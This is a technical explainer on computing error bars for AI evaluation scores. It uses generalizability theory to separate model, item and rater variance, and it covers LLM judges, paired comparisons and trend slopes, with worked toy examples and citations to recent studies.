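# Accounting for rater and item structure when computing uncertainty in AI evaluations

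## What an evaluation score averages over

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of questions or tasks, a person or program scores each attempt, and the evaluators publish the average. Developers quote these averages when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models or track progress over the years. Different tasks or a different scorer would have produced a somewhat different average, so careful evaluators add an error bar, a range that indicates how much the average might have changed.

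An error bar is easy to compute when the scores are independent, but scores in AI evaluations seldom are. For example, several tasks come from the same software project, or one person marks dozens of answers, and any peculiarity of that project or person affects a whole batch of scores. Psychologists and educational testers worked out how to handle such batches half a century ago. AI evaluators came to the problem late, and many published results still have no error bar.

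### A small table of scores

Suppose two coding models, A and B, each attempt four programming tasks. Tasks P1 and P2 come from a parser's repository, and W1 and W2 come from a web server's repository. Two raters, Ruth and Omar, each mark every solution out of ten.

| Task | Repository | Model A, Ruth | Model A, Omar | Model B, Ruth | Model B, Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | parser | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
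| P2 | parser | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| W1 | web server | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| W2 | web server | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Model A averages 6.0 over its eight marks and model B 5.5. The usual error bar starts from the standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise with fresh scores:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of scores and s is their standard deviation. To calculate s, we add up the squared distances of the scores from their average, divide by n − 1 and take the square root. For model A the squared distances add up to 36, so s = √(36/7) = 2.27 and the standard error is 2.27/√8 = 0.80. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, here from 4.4 to 7.6. For pass/fail scores the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate, so a model that solves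 70 percent of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Dividing by √n is valid only if the scores are independent, meaning that one score's error doesn't help predict any other's. In general, the variance of an average is the sum of the scores' variances and the covariances between all ordered pairs of different scores, divided by n². Independence makes every covariance zero, which leaves s²/n. Duplicating model A's eight marks, for example, adds no information, but it raises n to 16 and lowers the computed standard error from 0.80 to 0.55.

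The marks in the table have causes in common. All four marks in the row for P1 depend on one task, so ambiguous instructions could lower them all. P1 and P2 share a repository, so a model that saw a lot of parser code in training will probably do well on both. Omar's marking habits affect both of his columns. His marks for model A are always exactly one point below Ruth's, so they add no information to hers about which tasks are hard for model A.

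One remedy is to average the scores within each task or repository and compute the standard error from those averages. Model A's averages on the four tasks are 7.5, 8.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the same formula with n = 4 gives a standard error of 1.19. Its averages on the two repositories are 8.0 and 4.0, and with n = 2 the standard error is 2.00. The overall average stays at 6.0. The effect is similar but less extreme in larger data sets. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 groups of 8 to 24 related questions. Standard errors that allowed for the groups were on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones in three settings. The ratio was largest where the groups were biggest and their questions most alike.

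### The vocabulary

Each task in the table is an *item*, meaning one question or task on which a model is scored. Ruth and Omar are *raters*. A rater can also be a language model, which is then called an LLM judge. Item, repository and rater are all *facets*, or conditions of the measurement that could have been different.

Tasks and raters are *crossed* because both raters marked every task. Tasks are *nested* in repositories because each task belongs to only one; P1, for example, belongs to the parser. If Ruth had marked only the parser tasks and Omar only the web server tasks, raters and repositories would have been confounded, and we could not have separated a rater's harshness from a repository's difficulty.

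An *interaction* is a difference between models that depends on some other facet. On average, Omar marks A one point lower than Ruth does and B one point higher, perhaps because he likes B's style of commenting. Ruth has A ahead by 1.5 points, while Omar has B ahead by 0.5. If Omar were simply strict, he would take a point off both models and the gap between them would stay the same. As it is, the published gap of 0.5 in A's favour depends on who did the marking, and adding twenty more tasks with the same two raters would not change that.

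Some facets do not appear in the table because the study used only one level of each. Both models ran once, with one prompt and one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions), so no calculation on the sixteen marks can recover how they would have changed under another prompt. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, names four main sources of variability in AI evaluation: prompt format, randomness in a model's output, disagreement among raters, and the choice of benchmark items. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, adds hardware and the agent's environment.

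### Fixed or random

The right standard error for model A could be 0.80, 1.19 or 2.00, depending on what someone wants to claim about the model. The quantity a study tries to estimate is its *estimand*. A facet is *fixed* if the claim concerns only the levels the study used, and *random* if those levels stand in for a larger population. A benchmark with tasks from 12 repositories can support a claim about those 12 or about repositories like them, and the two claims need different error bars even though the scores are the same.

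The toy table makes the difference plain. In each row below, Ruth and Omar are fixed.

| Claim about model A | Random facets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Its average on these four tasks, with these solutions | none | 0 |
| Its average on tasks like these from the parser and the web server | task | 0.35 |
| Its average on tasks from repositories like these two | repository and task | 2.00 |

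The standard error of 0.35 is small because it treats the two repositories as fixed, so the gap between the parser (8.0) and the web server (4.0) doesn't add to it. Chance enters only through which tasks were drawn from each repository, and model A's task averages differ by just one point within a repository. For repositories in general, the four-point gap does matter, because it suggests that a third repository might score almost anywhere. The naive 0.80 fits none of the three claims. It is more than twice as large as it should be for these two repositories and less than half as large as it should be for repositories in general. Even the 2.00 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With only two observations, the correct multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 12.7, so the interval extends about 25 points either way on a ten-point scale, which is too wide to support any claim about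 repositories in general.

When raters are also treated as random, no single grouping of the marks captures both rater and task variation, because raters and tasks are crossed. Generalizability theory was developed largely to add up such overlapping sources of error.

Models can be treated as either fixed or random. Mandujano Reyes treats them as fixed and the questions as random, which suits a leaderboard whose readers care about the models on it. Anand (2026) wanted to know how finely a benchmark can separate AI systems in general, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats its 42 systems as a sample.

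Tasks and repositories are usually not drawn at random, which is a reason to object to treating them as random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1 percent used random sampling for at least part of their items, while 7.0 percent used it alone. Others used whatever data was available. The objection is sound, but it does little to justify the narrower error bar that comes from treating repositories as fixed. A standard error with repositories as a random facet shows how much the average would vary if the benchmark's makers had drawn repositories at random from some population. If they picked convenient or famous ones, there is also a bias of unknown size, and the claim about repositories in general is weaker than the error bar suggests. An author who finds that unacceptable can limit the claim to the repositories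 in the benchmark.

### Words, examinees and language models

Coleman raised this problem in 1964 for psychology experiments that use lists of words, and Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment behind it. An experimenter who believes that people handle nouns better than verbs picks a few of each at random, tests a group of volunteers and finds a statistically significant difference. A rival who believes the opposite picks different words and finds a significant difference the other way. Across English as a whole, there is no difference. Both experimenters treated their volunteers as a sample of people but treated their words as the entire language. Testing more volunteers on the same words would only have made each experimenter more confident.

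An experimenter can avoid sampling words by testing all of them if they form a short closed list. For language in general, Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that there are too many possible words and sentences for any list to exhaust, so the materials have to be a sample. The same is true of programming tasks.

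Clark's remedy combined a test across participants with a test across words. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated the use of either test alone and found that in extreme cases it gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that the combined test was very conservative when words differed little from one another, so it would miss real effects. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues nonetheless credited Clark with a profound effect on how researchers had analysed such experiments over the previous 20 years, though they thought misconceptions about his argument were common.

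Educational testers had a similar concern: an examinee's mark depends on which tasks are on the test and who grades it, and both could have been different. Generalizability theory addresses this problem, and Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave it its standard treatment in a 1972 monograph. Shavelson and Webb, in *Generalizability Theory*, date the first article to 1963 and describe the theory as one of the "multifaceted errors" of a measurement. Brennan and Liao (2022), in *G Theory References*, say its origins could go back to the 1920s.

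Ball and colleagues applied Clark's point to language models with a deliberately trivial task. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 500 random lists of 20 words, all "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. It was right 48.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points by the standard formula. Accuracy rose to 76.2 percent when they put the list before the question instead of after it. It fell to 29.6 percent when they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The 4.4-point margin was correct only for counting mangoes and peaches with one phrasing. For the broader claim that GPT-4 can count, it was, as Ball and colleagues put it, no more than a lower bound. Newer models may well do this task without trouble, but the margin is calculated the same way for any model and any task.

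### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Error bars were still unusual in AI evaluation in 2024. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, had popularised confidence intervals for its ratings. For question-and-answer tests, Miller named the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a notable exception but criticised its intervals. They were probably too narrow on reading tests in which several questions share a passage. They tended to be too wide on tests that give partial credit, because Meta had used the formula for pass/fail scores.

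Bean and colleagues found that 16.0 percent of 445 benchmarks, from conference papers between 2018 and 2024, came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Charts from AI companies have lately shown more error bars. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looked informally at recent charts and complains in Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that nearly all the bars extend one standard error either way. Such a bar has only about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value, and it often has no clear label. The only report Arawjo found with 95 percent intervals came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

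The most detailed recent count is Anand's. It covers papers that compare AI systems by the scores of an LLM judge, which is where raters matter most. Anand assembled 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026 with search queries settled in advance, sampled 320 of them and successfully classified 312. Of these, 227 reported a judged comparison, so the rates rest on 227 papers and not on 628. (The caption above the published rates gives 92, at odds with the text.)

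| What the paper discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of evaluation items | 70.0% |
| Any uncertainty (interval, standard deviation or test) | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluators repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| Control for the order in which the judge saw the answers | 15.9% |

A language model classified the papers and had to quote the passage behind each answer. Anand then had a person classify 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model agreed 88 percent of the time overall, and they differed on only one paper when judging whether repetition was mentioned. The figure for uncertainty is less reliable, because agreement on it was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Anand's abstract gives a range of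 46 to 67 percent. The figure for repetition is, if anything, too high, because it also counts papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers.

The difference between 16 percent and 46 percent may not reflect progress. Bean and colleagues looked at papers that introduce benchmarks, while Anand looked at papers that use a judge to compare systems, and the periods barely overlap. Anand's criterion is also easy to meet. A paper counts as having reported its uncertainty even if it divides s by √n over every judgment, as if sixteen marks from two raters on four tasks were independent.

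## Splitting score variance into model, item and rater parts

The standard error s/√n comes from pooling all sources of score variance and dividing the total by the number of scores. Generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source and divides it by the number of times the study sampled that source. An evaluation in which 4 raters each score 100 items has 400 scores per model but only 4 raters, so its error bar should be computed with the rater variance divided by 4, not 400.

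The simplest full design crosses models, items and raters. The measurement researcher Robert Brennan worked through the same algebra for a writing test in a 1992 instructional module, with students in place of models and essay prompts in place of items.

### The seven components

The score that rater r gives model m on item i is a sum of effects:

score = μ + m + i + r + mi + mr + ir + e

Here μ is the average over all models, items and raters. The single letters are main effects. For a model, m is its long-run average minus μ, and i and r are defined the same way for items and raters. The pairs of letters are interactions, and e is whatever remains. The theory assumes that the effects average zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of seven *variance components*. The values below are invented, for scores between 0 and 1.

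| Component | What it looks like in practice | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Model, σ²(m) | One model is better than another across all items and raters | 0.010 |
| Item, σ²(i) | A question is hard for every model | 0.060 |
| Rater, σ²(r) | A rater marks every model harshly | 0.010 |
| Model-item, σ²(mi) | A model is unusually bad at geometry, or saw one of the questions in training | 0.050 |
| Model-rater, σ²(mr) | A rater likes one model's style | 0.002 |
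| Item-rater, σ²(ir) | A rater misreads the answer key for one question and marks every model down on it | 0.010 |
| Residual, σ²(e) | A rater takes against one model's answer to one question, or just slips | 0.080 |

The total variance is 0.222. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.10 among models, 0.24 among items and about 0.04 for raters' leanings towards particular models.

Models account for only 4.5 percent of the variance of a single score in this example. That is similar to the 4.1 to 4.5 percent Anand found when nine LLM judges scored answers to two sets of open-ended questions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Such a small share can still be enough to tell models apart, because averaging over items and raters shrinks every variance component except the model's own.

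The model-item component is often large and is easily mistaken for noise. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeatedly ran reasoning methods and models on several benchmarks. Item difficulty and the interactions of systems with items and benchmarks dominated the variance, while differences between complete runs explained about 1 percent and roughly a quarter remained unexplained. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) tested whether such interactions help to predict held-out answers. For 100 language models, including them lowered average log loss (a penalty for poor predictions) from 0.3538 to 0.3320, and it helped in all ten ways of holding out data. A model's odd failures are therefore partly predictable from its other failures, at least within the same group of models and items.

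Student scores show a similar pattern. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) reanalysed a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks and three raters marked each one from 0 to 4. The variance component was 0.298 for students and 0.493 for the student-task interaction. Apart from the residual, all the components involving raters were close to zero, which Brennan attributed to clear scoring rules and good training.

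### Estimating the components from mean squares

We can't observe the effects directly, so we estimate them from averages. The sixteen marks that Ruth and Omar gave models A and B illustrate the method. Model A averages 6.0 and model B 5.5, each 0.25 away from the overall average of 5.75. To get the *mean square* for models, we square those distances, add them up, multiply by the number of marks in each average (eight) and divide by the number of models minus one, which gives 8 × (0.0625 + 0.0625)/1 = 1.0.

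For an interaction, we use the difference between an average and the value the main effects predict. Ruth and Omar both average 5.75 overall, so neither is harsher, and we would expect Ruth's average for model A to equal A's overall average of 6.0, but it is 6.5. All four combinations of model and rater differ from their predicted values by 0.5, and each is an average of four marks, so the model-rater mean square is 4 × (4 × 0.25)/1 = 4.0.

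A mean square for models would be above zero even if all the models were equally good, because some would be luckier than others in their items and raters. Its expected value is

σ²(e) + nᵣσ²(mi) + nᵢσ²(mr) + nᵢnᵣσ²(m)

where nᵢ and nᵣ are the numbers of items and raters. To isolate σ²(m), we subtract the other terms, which we estimate from the other mean squares. Brennan's module gives the subtraction for every component. Below, nₘ is the number of models and MS stands for mean square.

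| Component | MS in the toy table | Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.00 | [MS(m) − MS(mi) − MS(mr) + MS(e)] / nᵢnᵣ | −0.42 |
| Item | 17.17 | [MS(i) − MS(mi) − MS(ir) + MS(e)] / nₘnᵣ | 4.17 |
| Rater | 0.00 | [MS(r) − MS(mr) − MS(ir) + MS(e)] / nₘnᵢ | −0.50 |
| Model-item | 0.50 | [MS(mi) − MS(e)] / nᵣ | 0.17 |
| Model-rater | 4.00 | [MS(mr) − MS(e)] / nᵢ | 0.96 |
| Item-rater | 0.17 | [MS(ir) − MS(e)] / nₘ | 0.00 |
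| Residual | 0.17 | MS(e) | 0.17 |

Two of the estimates are negative, although a variance can't be. The raters disagreed so much about which model was better that we would expect that disagreement alone to produce a bigger gap between the models' averages than the half point observed. The subtraction therefore gives a negative number. These marks are no evidence that A and B differ in general.

*On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, a paper on agreement between medical observers, describes two ways a variance estimate can come out negative. One is sampling variation, which is enough to explain a negative estimate in a table with two models and two raters. The other is a negative correlation between scores that share a rater, which the sum of effects above cannot represent. Having raters rank the models against each other, for instance, creates such a correlation, since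 raising one model means lowering another. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cites a result that negative estimates can be very likely when the true component is just above zero and the experiment has fewer than 5 treatments and 25 replicates.

The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. Anand does this only when reporting shares of variance and keeps the raw values when adding up the error. That seems better, because raising only the negative estimates biases the sum upwards. Another option is to fit a mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which does not allow negative values. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on physiological measurements, objects that an estimate at zero then has no standard error, and recommends Bayesian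 models instead. With complete data and no negative estimates, the choice hardly matters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings by language models, and the two methods agreed to three decimal places.

### One score per cell

The residual combines the three-way interaction between model, item and rater with one-off rating error. If a rater gives model B's answer to one question a surprisingly low mark, the rater may have a stable objection to that answer, which would be an interaction, or may have made a slip they wouldn't repeat. A single score for each combination of model, item and rater isn't enough to separate the two, so the rater has to mark the same answer again.

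Anand therefore had each judge score each answer three times. This failed at first because the service that relayed the requests returned stored responses instead of new ones. As a result, 99.8 percent of the repeated cells were identical to the byte, and the noise appeared to be zero.

Marking the same answer again doesn't show how much a model's score would change if the model were run again. If a model answers each item once and all the raters mark that one answer, a lucky answer raises every rater's mark together. That luck is counted in the model-item component, and more marking can't separate it out. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook notes that after one attempt at a pass/fail test, the estimated chance of passing is either 0 or 1, so a real strength looks the same as a lucky guess. The variance of a single pass/fail result is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. It is 0.25 for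 an item that the model passes half the time and 0.09 for one that it passes nine times out of ten.

Evaluators often do not need to separate the noise in the residual from the three-way interaction. If the next study will also collect one score per cell, both parts shrink at the same rate. The distinction matters if they are considering repeated scoring, which reduces the noise but not the three-way interaction.

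### Absolute and relative error

The components describe single scores, but evaluators publish averages. A model's average over nᵢ items and nᵣ raters contains the average of nᵢ item effects, which has variance σ²(i)/nᵢ, and the average of nᵣ rater effects, which has variance σ²(r)/nᵣ. An interaction between items and raters has nᵢnᵣ separate values to average over. Adding up everything except the model's own effect gives the *absolute error variance*:

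absolute = σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mr)/nᵣ + σ²(ir)/nᵢnᵣ + σ²(e)/nᵢnᵣ

With the invented components, 100 items and 4 raters, the variance of one model's average is 0.0006 + 0.0025 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.000025 + 0.0002, or about 0.0043, so its standard error is 0.066. The naive formula pools the six components into a variance of about 0.212 and divides by 400 scores, which gives a standard error of 0.023. That is almost three times too small, mostly because the formula divides the rater component by 400 when there were only four raters.

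The standard error of 0.066 applies to a claim that generalizes to other items and raters like these. For a claim about only these four raters, the terms σ²(r)/nᵣ and σ²(mr)/nᵣ drop out and the standard error falls to 0.036, which is still larger than the naive figure.

Rankings need a different calculation. All the models attempted the same items, so the average item effect is in every model's score, and so are the average rater effect and the average item-rater effect. When we subtract one model's average from another's, these three terms cancel. What remains is the *relative error variance*:

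relative = σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mr)/nᵣ + σ²(e)/nᵢnᵣ

In the example it is 0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.0002 = 0.0012. The variance of a difference between two models is twice that, because each model has its own error. The standard error of the difference is therefore √0.0024, or 0.049, which is smaller than the standard error of either model's score alone.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

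generalizability coefficient = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + relative]

dependability coefficient = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + absolute]

In the example, the generalizability coefficient is 0.010/0.0112 = 0.89 and the dependability coefficient is 0.010/0.0143 = 0.70. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), describes the generalizability coefficient as the expected squared correlation between the observed averages and the *universe scores*. A universe score is the average a model would get over every admissible item and rater. Choosing the best of several models calls for the generalizability coefficient. A developer who will release a model only if it scores above 0.70 on a safety test needs the dependability coefficient, because a lenient panel could raise the model's score above that threshold.

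Papers more often report agreement between raters, which differs from both coefficients. In the Californian science data, Brennan's formula for the correlation between two raters marking the same task gives 0.84, but the coefficient for one task and one rater is only 0.32. The correlation counts the large student-task component as signal, because both raters saw the student do the same task and no other. With five tasks and three raters the coefficient rises to 0.73, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra tasks. Kishore simulated language-model ratings designed to show the same gap. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93 on a standard index, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable raters.

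### What more items cannot fix

A *G-study* estimates the variance components. A *D-study* then holds those components fixed and puts the planned numbers of items and raters into the formulas above to predict the precision of a new design. Here are the predictions for the invented example.

| Items | Raters | Generalizability | Dependability | Standard error of one model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
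| 100 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.110 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| No limit | 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.055 |

One rater with unlimited items does worse than four raters with 100. As nᵢ grows, every term in the relative error with nᵢ underneath it goes to zero, and σ²(mr)/nᵣ is left. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

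ceiling = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mr)/nᵣ]

For a single rater it is 0.010/0.012 = 0.83. Absolute error also includes the σ²(r)/nᵣ term, so the standard error of one model's average is at least 0.110 with one rater and at least 0.055 with four.

The number of items needed rises steeply near the ceiling. With one rater, reaching 0.80 takes 260 items, 0.82 takes 667 and 0.83 takes about 2,700, while no number of items reaches 0.84. Anand, who derived this ceiling for LLM judges, warns against quoting item counts for targets close to a ceiling, because a tiny change in the estimated components can make the target unreachable. Anand says that the algebra is standard and that the contribution is working out what it implies for judged benchmarks and measuring the effect. The measured ceilings for a single judge range from 0.60 to 0.99, depending on the questions, the judges and the scoring method.

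The older reliability formulas don't account for the ceiling. Testers have long used the Spearman-Brown formula to predict the reliability of a longer test. If a test has reliability ρ, the formula predicts 2ρ/(1 + ρ) for a test twice as long. Doubling our 100 items while keeping the same 4 raters should therefore raise reliability from 0.89 to 0.94, but the D-study predicts 0.92. Spearman-Brown gives a higher figure because it halves all of the error, including the part due to the raters, who haven't changed. Brennan's module has a similar example, in which the old formula gives 0.85 and the right answer is 0.82.

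The ceiling depends on treating raters as random. If a facet is fixed, its interaction with the models counts as signal. A developer who cares only about one particular judge's ratings can therefore count that judge's preferences as part of the real difference between the models, and adding items can then bring the coefficient arbitrarily close to 1. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three rating models as fixed raised the coefficient for twelve ratings per response from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is correct for claims about those three raters, but few people read a leaderboard to learn what its particular judges prefer.

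The same algebra applies to items and scaffolds. If evaluators add raters without limit but keep the same 100 items, σ²(mi)/nᵢ remains, and the ceiling is 0.95. If an evaluation uses a single scaffold, adding items or raters can't reduce the model-scaffold term.

### Naming the object of measurement

So far we have used scores to distinguish between models, which makes models what generalizability theory calls the *object of measurement*. The scores themselves don't determine this choice. Benchmark developers might instead want to know which items are hard, in which case differences between items are the signal and models are a source of error. With ten models and four raters, the relative error variance for an item is 0.050/10 + 0.010/4 + 0.080/40 = 0.0095, and the coefficient is 0.060/0.0695 = 0.86. This coefficient applies to ranking items by difficulty and is not evidence that a leaderboard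 ranks models reliably.

Recent studies of language models have chosen different objects of measurement, so a reliability of 0.9 would describe something different in each. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses item-observation pairs as the object and treats both the language model and the prompt as facets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses D-studies to predict the standard error of an overall average, and Anand reads it as taking the item as the object. In Kishore's simulation, the objects are emails by learners of English, and the language models only rate them.

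The choice between a model and a *system*, which is a model together with its prompt or scaffold, is harder. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a good match between a model and a scaffold is signal for a company choosing a product to deploy, but error for a researcher ranking the models alone. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, 55.7 percent of the variance between systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. On a set of questions that Anand had selected because they separated systems well, none of the variance between systems came from this source. When Anand made the model, not the system, the object of measurement, the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench dropped from 0.60 to 0.40, using the same scores.

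### How much the models differ

Both coefficients have σ²(m) in the numerator, so they depend on which models are in the study. Suppose we keep the 100 items and 4 raters but compare only the leading models, whose variance is 0.002 instead of 0.010. The generalizability coefficient falls from 0.89 to 0.63, even though the error variance is still 0.0012 and two models whose scores differ by a given amount are as easy to tell apart as before. Adding a few very weak models, so that the variance is 0.040, raises the coefficient to 0.97. An evaluator could therefore raise a benchmark's reported reliability by including models that nobody would use.

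This happens with real models too. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell from 4.5 to 2.8 percent on MT-Bench and from 16.6 to 1.9 percent on the specially selected questions. It fell much less proportionally on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended questions, from 19.2 to 15.7 percent. So a coefficient from a wide mix of old and new models is a poor guide to whether the benchmark can separate the best current models.

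*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which responses are the object of measurement. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked a bank of responses against yes/no criteria. KR-20, a reliability index equivalent to the generalizability coefficient for a design with items as the only facet, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no marking errors. Treating 0.52 as a grade for the judge would therefore wrongly attribute a property of the responses to the judge.

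The model component is also usually the hardest to estimate. A study may have thousands of scores, but its estimate of σ²(m) has only as many degrees of freedom as the number of models minus one. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for σ²(m) was wider than the estimate, while the interval for the smallest detectable difference, which depends only on error variance, was about 7 percent either way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had five models with complete data on four scaffolds and four benchmarks. Its generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the data were compatible with almost any conclusion about the benchmarks' reliability. Any facet with few levels has the same problem. Kishore estimated the variance in severity among three rating models at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

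Brennan recommends always reporting the estimated components, and often reporting the error variances alongside the coefficients. For a study of five or six models, the error variances should come first, because they don't require an estimate of how much models in general differ, and readers can use the components to calculate the coefficient for whatever group of models interests them.

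## Why a score, a comparison and a trend need different error bars

With 100 items and 4 raters, the standard error in the invented example was 0.066 for one model's score and 0.049 for the difference between two models. The second is smaller because effects that all models share, such as a rater's strictness, cancel in the subtraction, as they also do in a yearly trend.

### Scores, differences and slopes as weighted sums

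Most of what evaluators report about a group of models is a weighted sum of the models' average scores. A single score gives one model a weight of 1, an average of five models gives each a weight of 0.2, and a difference between two models gives them weights of +1 and −1. The slope of an ordinary least-squares trend line gives a model released at time t the weight (t − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the average release date. For five models spaced evenly over one year, the weights are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

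Suppose all the models attempt the same items and face the same raters. A hard set of items shifts every average by the same amount, so it shifts the estimate by that amount times the sum of the weights. An interaction affects each model separately, so its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

variance = (Σw)² × shared + Σw² × relative

The relative error variance is 0.0012, as before. The shared part is σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(ir)/nᵢnᵣ, or 0.0031. The naive standard errors in the table come from dividing each model's pooled variance of 0.212 by its 400 scores.

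| Estimand | Σw | Σw² | Naive SE | Correct SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| Average score of five models | 1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Difference between two models | 0 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| Slope per year, five models | 0 | 1.6 | 0.029 | 0.044 |

When the weights add up to 1, the estimate is a level and the shared part counts in full. Averaging five models hardly helps, because the same four raters marked all of them. When the weights add up to zero, the estimate is a *contrast*, and only the interactions and the residual are left. For a slope, Σw² equals 1/Σ(t − t̄)², so

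variance of the slope = relative / Σ(t − t̄)²

which here is 0.0012/0.625 = 0.0019.

### Paired comparison

Evaluators can get this cancellation without estimating any variance components. In a *paired comparison*, they subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and compute the standard error from the differences. In Ruth and Omar's table, model A leads model B by 1.0, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5 on the four tasks. These differences average 0.5, with a standard error of 0.35. An unpaired calculation, which combines the two models' separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), gives 1.49. Both models did better on the parser than on the web server, and pairing removes that common pattern. It does not remove the raters' disagreement. If we treat raters as random and pair by rater, model A's average lead is 1.5 for one rater and −0.5 for the other, which gives a standard error of 1.0.

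Miller gives a formula that readers can apply to published results if the developer reports ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores across items:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. In Miller's worked example, the correlation ρ is 0.5, so pairing should halve the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller mistakenly reduces it by only a third, to 1/9. The error carries over into Miller's estimate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80 percent of the time. The correct number is about 727.

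How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired variance of a difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores on the same items. As a rule of thumb, on a test with automatic scoring, the ordinary error bar for one model is about right for the difference between two models of similar ability.

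Wang separates the noise from choosing questions from the noise in a model's answers to a given question. The second kind was usually larger in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers per question also reduces the uncertainty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a z of 1.7 (the difference divided by its standard error, where 1.96 is the conventional threshold), and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The averaged result compares stretches of training rather than two finished models,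 which is a slightly different question.

Leaderboards usually print one error bar per model, but Wang points out that no single bar can be right for every comparison. Two versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than the difference between either version's score and an unrelated model's. The weighted-sum formula assumes that different models' interactions are uncorrelated, so the 0.049 in the table is probably too large for closely related models. Computing the standard error from the paired differences is safer.

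### Too narrow or too wide

For an average score, the naive error bar is never too wide if items and raters are random. It divides every variance component by the total number of scores, and the correct divisor for each component is never larger than that.

For a contrast, the naive calculation makes two errors that work in opposite directions. It includes the shared effects, which ought to cancel, and it divides the interactions by too large a number. The result is too wide when

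σ²(i) + σ²(r) + σ²(ir) > (nᵣ − 1)σ²(mi) + (nᵢ − 1)σ²(mr)

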